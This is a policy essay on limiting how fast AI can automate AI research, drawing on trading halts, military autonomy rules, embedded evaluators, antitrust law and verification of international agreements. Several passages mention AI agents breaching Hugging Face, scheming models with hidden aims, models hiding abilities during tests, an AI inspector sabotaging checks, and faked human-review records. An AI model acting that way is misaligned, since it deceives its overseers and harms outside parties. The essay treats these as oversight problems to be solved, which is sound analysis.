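Batching orders into auctions would weaken the advantage of speed. A firm that is 100 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only from news that arrives in the last 100 microseconds before an auction, which is 0.1% of the interval between auctions. If several fast firms see that an offer at £10.01 is out of date, they would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards £10.05. In a letter to an American regulator, Budish and colleagues added that batching would probably make very brief crashes less likely, because the present market design assumes that computers are infinitely fast.

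No regulator has imposed such auctions across the American or British stock markets. Taiwan's stock exchange ran batch auctions, most recently every five seconds, until it switched to continuous trading in 2020. Some European exchanges offer short auctions alongside continuous trading, so firms can still compete on speed. Exchanges have little reason to end this competition themselves. a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of an investment firm, describes a talk in which Budish discusses how exchanges earn money from data and speed, and how this affects their willingness to change the market's design.

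### Trading halts

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far. American regulators and exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the present rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The first two halts don't apply late in the afternoon. A 7% fall stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

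These halts cover every American stock exchange at once, so traders can't switch to one that stays open. A firm that wanted to ignore the halt would also have trouble finding anyone to trade with.

A halt can help even when it is too short for people to check anything. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply within minutes. An automatic safeguard in Chicago paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price then steadied and began to recover. The pause gave buyers' orders time to arrive. Nobody verified the trading programs during the pause, so the episode supports slowing machines down but not human review in particular. The batch auctions and IEX's delay would also end long before a person could react.

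China had a much worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 its regulators introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall in the market and closure for the day after a 7% fall. Both were triggered on two days in the same week, and the second of those trading days lasted less than half an hour. The regulators then suspended the scheme. Many observers blamed investors who had rushed to sell before trading was halted, although bad economic news also played a part. AI companies that expected a pause at a known capability threshold might similarly rush to finish their training runs before reaching it.

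### Waiting for approval in combat

The military argument for speed is clearest in defence. Suppose 30 drones will reach a ship within 60 seconds, and an officer needs 10 seconds to approve each shot. The officer can approve only six shots, so the other 24 drones get through unless the ship's weapons can fire without approval. More officers would help, but an attacker can probably add cheap drones faster than a navy can train officers.

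In April 2026 the Pentagon applied this reasoning to its forces as a whole. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine warns that faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". People now initiate actions, but the doctrine describes future systems in which AI would initiate them and people would monitor. On the ship, an officer who only monitored would still have time to examine only six targets, and the weapons would fire at the other 24 unexamined. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

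Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, makes the main counter-argument in his book *Army of None* (2018). He warns of a "flash war", in which two sides' automated systems react to each other and escalate before anyone can intervene, much as trading programs did in 2010. Nobody has the authority to halt a war the way a regulator can halt a stock market. The political scientist Michael Horowitz also argues in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that a country has more reason to strike first in a crisis if it expects to lose quickly when attacked at machine speed.

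The danger of an accidental war depends on both sides. Suppose that on each day of a 30-day crisis, each side's automated system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a fight by mistake, and that a human check would prevent 95% of these mistakes. If neither side has the check, the chance of an accidental fight is about 5.8%. If both have it, the chance is about 0.3%. If only one side has it, the chance is about 3.1%, so that side accepts slower weapons but gets only about half the reduction in risk that it would get if both sides had the check.

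These figures are invented, and no war has yet tested the argument. The arguments for and against speed mostly concern different decisions. A ship under attack may have only seconds to fire at incoming drones, while a government deciding whether to start or widen a war can often wait. In 1983 a warning system reported American missiles, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, with only minutes to decide, correctly judged it a false alarm.

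### The American rule on human judgement

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. The directive requires that these weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and compliance with the law of war.

The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Breaking Defense reported that Horowitz, who led the 2023 update, told reporters it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons, but the directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks. People may exercise their judgement when they design, test or deploy a weapon, without having to do so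 again when it fires, so the directive is much looser than a limit to human review speed.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risk that a rapid update would shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 wording is probably still in force.

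Congress has considered putting the rule into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June that would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never had a clear definition, and specify some of its requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down, and the weapon would have to record how it chose its targets. The draft would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. The draft, which was not yet law, also urged the Pentagon to make the greatest possible use of the technology.

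The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. It is due to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

An AI supplier that limits how its models are used can lose business to other vendors. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* recounts that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and bought AI from other vendors. Anthropic sued. Trump's June memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict government use.

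### Why some limits held

The American trading halts have lasted mainly because one authority can apply them to every exchange. IEX could set rules only for itself, and most trading stayed with its competitors. Taiwan's auctions also lasted for years while one exchange set the rules, until that exchange decided to end them.

Limits on decision speed are also easier to maintain when the rule-maker isn't one of the competitors. The SEC doesn't trade shares and gains nothing from a faster market. The Pentagon sets the rules for its own forces while competing with other countries' forces, so it has a reason to loosen those rules whenever it fears falling behind. Neither the Pentagon nor Congress can bind other countries without an international agreement.

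Two Pentagon rules from September 2026 show this tension. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must now review and approve any AI-generated change to software functions critical to safety or security. This is close to a review limit, and the department can impose it on all its programming teams, so no team loses work to another that skips the review. Three weeks later, Hegseth ordered faster approval of defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish weapons reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need, and officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. The order doesn't change the rules for using these weapons in the field, but it puts pressure on reviewers to approve requests.

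Exchanges can enforce trading rules because every order passes through their computers, which record when it arrived. Violations of the military rule are much harder to detect. Two drones might differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval, and a rival who inspected the hardware couldn't tell which was which. Even within the Pentagon, an official can't easily tell whether an operator used "appropriate" judgement when nobody has defined the word.

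Traders also have selfish reasons to accept some limits. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, one of the largest American trading firms, sent many unwanted orders and cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Other firms could see that their own software might ruin them as quickly, so they had good reason to want limits on orders and a way to switch the software off.

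Armies have a similar reason to be careful, because fast weapons can kill people on their own side. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. The 2012 directive addressed the danger of such an "unintended engagement". The Federation of American Scientists quotes its definition of the term as force that damages people or objects "that human operators did not intend to be the targets". An army may still accept some of these accidents if it thinks it would lose more lives with slower weapons.

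### How AI research differs

Trading halts are short. The four in March 2020 stopped the American stock market for a total of one hour, out of more than 1,600 trading hours that year. If AI companies had to stop for three weeks of review every three months, they would lose about 23% of their research time. Traders can tolerate rare, brief interruptions, but AI companies would have an incentive to evade such long and regular ones.

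A halt also stops firms from competing, since none can gain on another while nobody can trade. During a pause in AI training, researchers can still plan experiments and improve their methods, so a company with better researchers could move ahead. A company can also break the limit without anyone else's cooperation by training a model on its own computers. To enforce the limit as confidently as an exchange enforces a halt, regulators would have to build something like the exchange's record of orders inside each company.

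The temptation to evade a speed limit is also much greater in AI than in share trading. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage in shares is worth about $5 billion a year worldwide, while investors valued OpenAI alone at more than a trillion dollars in November 2026.

The harm from AI research may not fall on the company that causes it. Knight Capital's faulty software mostly hurt Knight Capital, and did so within an hour. The July breach by OpenAI's agents hit another company, Hugging Face. A scheming model might do no visible damage until long after its developer had profited from it. A company that feared losing control of its AI would have a selfish reason to wait, but it would be acting on a forecast, whereas trading firms can look at Knight Capital's losses.

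A trading halt, like Amodei's waiting period, ends after a set time. Under a review limit, reviewers might disagree for weeks about whether the checking was complete, while every waiting company pressed them to finish.

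## Setting a common limit for companies within one country

A market-wide trading halt applies to every American stock exchange, and a government could similarly require all its AI companies to wait for human review. None would then lose customers or researchers to a domestic rival by waiting. An American company 2 months ahead of another would keep that lead if both slowed to half speed, although foreign developers outside the rule would gain on both.

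A common review limit would slow some companies more than others. A company with ten times as many reviewers as its rival could use about ten times as much AI work. Companies would then compete to hire reviewers and give them better tools, which is healthier than competing to check less. But the rule would favour companies that can afford large staffs, so small developers might suspect their bigger rivals of wanting it for that reason.

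A government can also punish violators. In the first payoff table, each side gains 1 by breaking the limit, whatever the other does. A penalty F, which a violator pays with probability p, outweighs this gain if p × F is more than 1. If inspectors catch one violation in four, F must be above 4. If the payoff from breaking the limit alone rises from 5 to 20, the gain is 16 and F must be above 64, which may be more than any court would impose. If inspectors caught four violations in five, F would only have to be above 20.

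### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps towards common rules, which need not come strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.

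The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains that they might agree on capability checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into software by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that the model met set alignment standards before developing it further or releasing it. Companies could also limit the computing power they use in training, the kind of training they do, or their use of AI to improve AI. The third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, depends on whether states can verify one another's compliance.

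A checkpoint, like the capability thresholds OpenAI proposed, would not limit how fast an approved model worked. A limit on using AI to improve AI could serve as a review limit if companies agreed to use only results that people had verified. Amodei's later idea of a 60- to 90-day waiting period is a looser version of this limit. Companies would accept either limit only if they could tell whether their rivals were complying, so Amodei regards the evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment to pacing.

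### What an evaluator could learn about human review

An evaluator with access to a company's code records could count how many AI-written changes a person approved and how many received a comment, as He and colleagues did at a software company. These counts would show whether the company skipped review, but not whether staff read the changes they approved. To check that, the evaluator could pick 50 approved changes at random and ask each approver to explain the change. If 15 of them couldn't, roughly 30% of the company's approvals probably weren't human verification. The evaluator could also plant known faults and count how many the reviewers caught. To do this well, evaluators would need to choose whom they question, and staff would need to be able to answer without fear of their managers.

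There is a stronger case for having evaluators work inside a company than for having them test a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose long before any release, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors and controls its models, including through human review, and an outsider can't learn this from the model alone.

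### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. With this access, METR could probably study how people review ordinary code, but it would be harder for it to judge whether reviewers understood a change that an AI made to a model's architecture.

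METR had already spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Different analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gives 1.4 times. If a regulator had capped improvement at 1.5 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would have exceeded the cap under some of these analyses but not others.

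The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported METR's finding that human researchers remained in control of the process. This finding doesn't establish how much of the AI's work anyone checked, because a researcher can direct a project without verifying everything the AI does in it. Outsiders can't examine much of the evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a legitimate commercial concern, but the redactions leave readers dependent on METR's judgement.

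Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. The leaders of Google and xAI also supported Amodei's call within a day, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, but neither company appears to have announced a comparable programme.

OpenAI's programme began with agreements with four organisations, which it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether its models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire,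 which studies what happens inside AI models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers. None of the four organisations has been assigned to measure how much AI work people verify.

The access is also narrower than an employee's. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's team may speak only to staff whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Under these rules, a reviewer's private admission to approving changes unread might never appear in a report.

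Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, which seems right, at least for the first phase.

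Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators and negotiate what the evaluators may see, whereas a bank does neither with its supervisor. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against such commercial ties. A law could remove this conflict of interest by having a public body appoint the evaluators and bill the companies.

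### An agreement to pause together

Companies or a government must agree on a common limit before evaluators can check compliance with it. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how companies might do this. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it, hold back similar models, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would be notified and do the same. They would all resume after analysing the danger, adding precautions and meeting agreed safety thresholds.

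A company that found a danger would lose less under this scheme than if it paused alone, because its rivals would have to pause similar work too. But Alaga and Schuett did not specify how dangerous a capability must be, or how similar another model must be, for the pause to apply. A model that hid its abilities during the test would pass it. Companies could turn the scheme into a review limit by agreeing to pause when the amount of unverified AI work exceeded a set level.

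### Why the agreement may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements as illegal per se, meaning that no justification can make them legal. Agreements between competitors to limit output are usually illegal per se, because buyers pay more when rivals all agree to produce less.

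Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might see a coordinated pause the same way, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public by lowering the quality of engineering.

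Alaga and Schuett described four versions of their pausing scheme, and Felstead finds that the antitrust risk depends on how firmly companies commit to pausing. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement to prosecute, but rivals can carry on. A formal agreement between companies is much riskier. Companies could instead each sign a contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt another's work. If a law required the pause, most of the antitrust risk would disappear because companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

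Felstead points out that the features that make a private agreement effective also make it easier to prosecute. A firm commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating would all help a court establish that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Even a company that expected to win might prefer to avoid years of litigation and the risk of damages of up to three times the harm. A promise by federal officials not to sue would not bind state attorneys general.

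Other antitrust lawyers are less pessimistic. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division. He argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and is lawful as an ancillary restraint, a restriction that serves a legitimate joint project. His argument is more convincing for a short pause tied to a specific danger than for a standing limit on the speed of research, which is harder to present as a minor part of another project.

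Companies could also break the law by agreeing to do too little for safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on reducing emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies that adopted a common review standard would therefore need to leave each member free to review more than the standard requires.

### Safer cooperation and proposed exemptions

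American antitrust agencies have accepted some cooperation on security since 2014, when they issued a statement on sharing information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covers technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to stop it, but not prices, output or business plans. By analogy, AI companies could probably share incident reports, model weaknesses and defence methods, and test models together. Agreements on release dates, training investment or the pace of innovation would be much riskier.

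Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes companies that promise to slow down together from companies that fund joint safety research but set their own timetables. The second arrangement is legally safer because it leaves the companies free to race, so it can't serve as a common limit. The research could still make a limit more useful, for instance by producing better tools for reviewers.

Companies could ask the Justice Department to state, in a business-review letter, whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. The department was also considering new guidance in September. The antitrust agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. New guidance might persuade courts, but it could not prevent private lawsuits, and only Congress could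 exempt companies from antitrust law.

Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, replied that his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver. Both may be right, since companies can discuss safety without agreeing to slow down. By October the request had grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

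### Objections from officials and competitors

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two agencies that enforce federal antitrust law. He said in September, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thinks they want barriers that protect them from new competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for a cartel. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver.

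These objections are strong against a limit that the leading companies design and enforce themselves. Three companies could set a standard that only they could afford to meet, then use it to keep a fourth out. The objections are weaker against a statute, because Congress could set the limit without granting any exemption and apply it only above a certain size. Large companies could still lobby for a threshold that suited them, but they would be doing so in public and against opposition.

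Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, questioned whether a coordinated slowdown was necessary. He argued that developers already have a strong reason to correct their models' behaviour, because customers won't buy a dangerous product. This incentive works for faults that customers can see and that hurt them, but it does little to protect anyone else, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Customers would also struggle to punish a company for its model's hidden aim before the model acted on it.

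Trump also disagreed with the call for a slowdown. His administration's objections matter more than Zuckerberg's because companies would have trouble getting a waiver or a statute without its support.

### Whether existing rules and proposals limit the pace

Most existing rules require companies to disclose information or accept audits. A few proposals would stop some work, but under different conditions than a review limit would.

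| Measure | Legal status | Would it slow AI research? |
|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Binding once in effect | No, they require disclosure |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No, it calls for controls and audits |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary contracts | No, but they could help check a limit |
| Amodei's June proposal | Not law | Mostly no, it could block a model's release |
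| IFP's thresholds | Not law | Yes, if the incentives were strong enough |
| Coordinated pausing by statute | Not law | Yes, after a model failed its tests |

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's September report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI said its November assessments supported its commitments under the accord (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). But if an auditor found that a company's AI was producing far more than its staff could check, the company would not have to slow down.

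California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require AI developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported these transparency laws when the risks were too uncertain for stricter rules. If developers also had to publish how much AI work people review, a regulator could use the figures to set a realistic limit.

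In the same June essay, Amodei called for binding federal rules modelled on those for aircraft. Outside experts would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated R&D that could bring about the other three sooner. The government could block the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. The company could still use a blocked model internally, so the proposal would restrict automated AI R&D less than its inclusion among the four dangers implies.

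OpenAI published a plan for federal rules in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes its "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Copying the existing transparency laws would give the country one set of disclosure rules without slowing AI developers. On 9 September, the company called for mandatory national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Its proposed capability thresholds could slow developers if they became law, though how much would depend on where officials set them.

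IFP wants Congress to start by requiring information specifically about automated AI R&D. Developers would have to disclose how they manage its risks and report incidents. The law would also protect whistleblowers, so a staff member who knew that colleagues were approving work unread could report it safely. IFP also recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These measures would help the government judge whether a limit was necessary.

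In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A large penalty could make every developer more careful, but a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a company might risk the penalty if it expected to earn much more by moving fast.

To impose a review limit, Congress would have to define what counts as verification and give inspectors a legal right to choose which work to examine and whom to question. It would also have to decide whether the limit covered models used only inside a company, where most automated AI R&D takes place. In June, Felstead saw no sign that even a simpler law, requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, was imminent.

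## Agreements between rival states and the detection of cheating

Congress could give inspectors powers over American laboratories but not over Chinese ones. If the United States and China agreed to limit automated AI R&D to the speed of human review, each would need evidence that the other was complying, and would have to open its own laboratories enough to provide such evidence in return.

An inspector would have to establish where a country's AI chips are, what they run, whether that work is automated AI R&D, and whether people reviewed it. Each of these is harder to establish than the one before, because data centres are large buildings, while carefully reading code leaves almost no trace.

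### Finding the chips

Inspectors could start counting chips at the factories. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, including TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The inspectors could compare the number of AI chips these companies had made with the number in declared data centres.

Small errors in counting AI chips matter when a country has many of them. Suppose it has ten million and inspectors can't account for 1%. The missing 100,000 would be about as many as OpenAI used for its largest training run. Some would be broken or in warehouses, but the inspectors couldn't rule out that others were in a secret data centre.

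The chip count would also depend partly on the records of the country being inspected. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. American officials can ask an American seller where an exported chip went, but they would need Chinese records to trace a chip that a Chinese company made and used at home. Export controls may slow China's AI programme, but they may also make a later agreement harder to check.

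A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Inspectors checking an agreement would therefore need rental records from countries that might not have signed it.

### Seeing what the chips run

Inspectors can learn something about a chip's work without reading any code, because training a model and running a finished one (inference) tend to draw power and use memory in different patterns. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that software could use such patterns to flag suspicious work, but doubts that most realistic rules would match them neatly. If an agreement allowed a new medical model but forbade a more capable general one, the two training runs might look much the same from outside.

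To tell them apart, inspectors could check the developer's own log of the training, which would include regular copies of the model. They would rerun short stretches chosen at random and compare the results with the log. If the developer had falsified 1% of the stretches, rerunning 300 randomly chosen ones would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of exposing at least one falsified stretch. Sampling works better here than against a single planted flaw, because hiding a long training run means falsifying many stretches of the log. However, it works only on chips that the inspectors know about.

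Neither government is likely to let its rival read its companies' code. Scher proposes having an AI system screen the code, experiment logs and research documents, and tell the inspectors only whether it found a violation. This protects trade secrets, but it brings back the problem of trusting an AI reviewer. Scher warns that someone could trick the system, or that the system might sabotage the inspection. The inspectors would also need proof that the system had examined the real code every time.

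### Recognising automated AI R&D

An AI agent that repairs a shop's website and one that improves a training algorithm may both write code on the same kind of chip, so an inspector can distinguish them only by what they write. AI companies already use classifiers, programs that sort text by its content, to detect prohibited uses of their models. Scher thinks companies could extend these to detect AI research without much difficulty, but would struggle to prove to a foreign inspector that the classifiers covered everything. Users or models could also disguise the work, for instance by presenting an experiment on a new training method as a student exercise.

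An inspector enforcing a ban on AI research can establish a violation by finding an agent designing a better training method. A review limit allows that work if a person verifies it before anyone builds on it, so the inspector would have to trace the work from the agent that produced it to the person who accepted it and confirm that nobody used it in between.

### Establishing that people reviewed the work

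A laboratory can produce approval records, the obvious evidence of human review, without any human reviewing the work. A short program can enter 10,000 approvals overnight under real employees' names, and an AI model can write a sensible comment for each one.

An inspector could catch the crudest fraud by dividing approvals by reviewers. If a laboratory employs 1,000 reviewers and reports 200,000 approvals a day, each reviewer approves 200 on average, or one every 2.4 minutes over an eight-hour day. Nobody reviews research code properly at that rate. But a government that had planned ahead could hire another 19,000 people, reducing the average to ten a day. The inspector could confirm that all 20,000 were at work, but not that they were reading the code they approved.

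Planting known faults to test reviewers might work inside one country, but it is more difficult between rivals because the host government would have to let foreigners insert bad code into some of its most sensitive research. A laboratory could also use an AI model to find the faults for its reviewers, who would then pass the test while relying on the model's judgment to approve everything else.

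Interviews about randomly chosen changes are harder to fake, at least if they are held in a room without computers. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff on site. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee such interviews to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher, but a reviewer is unlikely to admit that she approved work unread while an official from her own government is listening. She might also have to explain secret algorithms to a rival's inspector, so her country would want to exclude its most advanced research from the interviews, and that is where unreviewed work could do the most damage.

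Signed statements are easier to obtain than other evidence of compliance, but weaker. Scher considers having at least five employees from different divisions certify that their organisation is doing no banned research, and expects this to fail against a highly competent adversary. A statement that colleagues had read everything they approved would be even weaker evidence, since each signatory would know only about their own reading.

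States could avoid part of this difficulty by limiting how much work the AI can produce. Suppose a laboratory's 1,000 reviewers can each verify ten items a day, and an average item takes one chip two hours to produce. Producing the 10,000 items would take 20,000 chip-hours, or about 830 chips running all day. If the agreement allowed the laboratory to use only 830 chips for AI research agents, an inspector could count chips instead of judging how carefully the reviewers had read.

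A chip quota would hold the work to a speed at which people could check it, but it wouldn't show that anyone had checked it. The parties would also have to revise the quota often. If a more efficient model needed only one chip-hour per item, the same chips would produce 20,000 items a day, twice what the reviewers could handle. To set the new quota, the two governments would have to agree on how efficient each other's unreleased models were.

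### Scher's 28 methods

Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote about a stricter agreement, under which states would ban some kinds of AI research. He doesn't specify which kinds. He lists 28 methods that could make one state more confident that another was obeying the ban. Most of them would also be useful for a review limit.

| Aim | Number of methods | Examples | Use for a review limit |
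|---|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants | Could expose AI research outside declared laboratories |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, signed statements | Could show how much work AI produced, with some evidence of review |
| Checking the use of declared chips | 5 | Examining training runs for new methods, screening what models write | Could help enforce a chip quota |
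| Preventing the spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Securing models that can do AI research | Could keep them away from laboratories outside the limit |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the most effective against covert projects, and neither depends on new technology. He cites the SEC as a model for rewarding whistleblowers. It pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Exposing a secret government laboratory would be much riskier than exposing a bank, so Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

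For declared laboratories, he favours automated methods over human auditors, although human auditors have long been used elsewhere. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Those inspectors work for the government that licenses the plant, which is much easier to arrange than admitting a rival's officials.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent. A member state can demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, and the host can't refuse. No state has ever used this right. Governments might be just as reluctant to demand an inspection under an AI agreement, particularly if they expected the other side to demand one in return.

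Scher ranked the methods by informally judging their costs and benefits, and he is unsure how easily countries could check such a ban. He also warns that governments could misuse some of the methods to carry out political repression or suppress legitimate research. Software that records everything a researcher does on a work computer could help a foreign inspector, but also help the researcher's own government find dissidents.

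### Research that needs only eight chips

Most of these methods are weaker against an undeclared laboratory, so it matters how small such a laboratory could be. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind the large models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s, a common type of Nvidia AI chip, or around 10²¹ calculations in total. Eight H100s would fit in one server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that size in the world.

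Eight H100s running at about 40% of their top speed would perform 10²¹ calculations in roughly four days. A country that wanted to develop new algorithms in secret could therefore spread the work over hundreds of ordinary offices without building anything that looked like a data centre.

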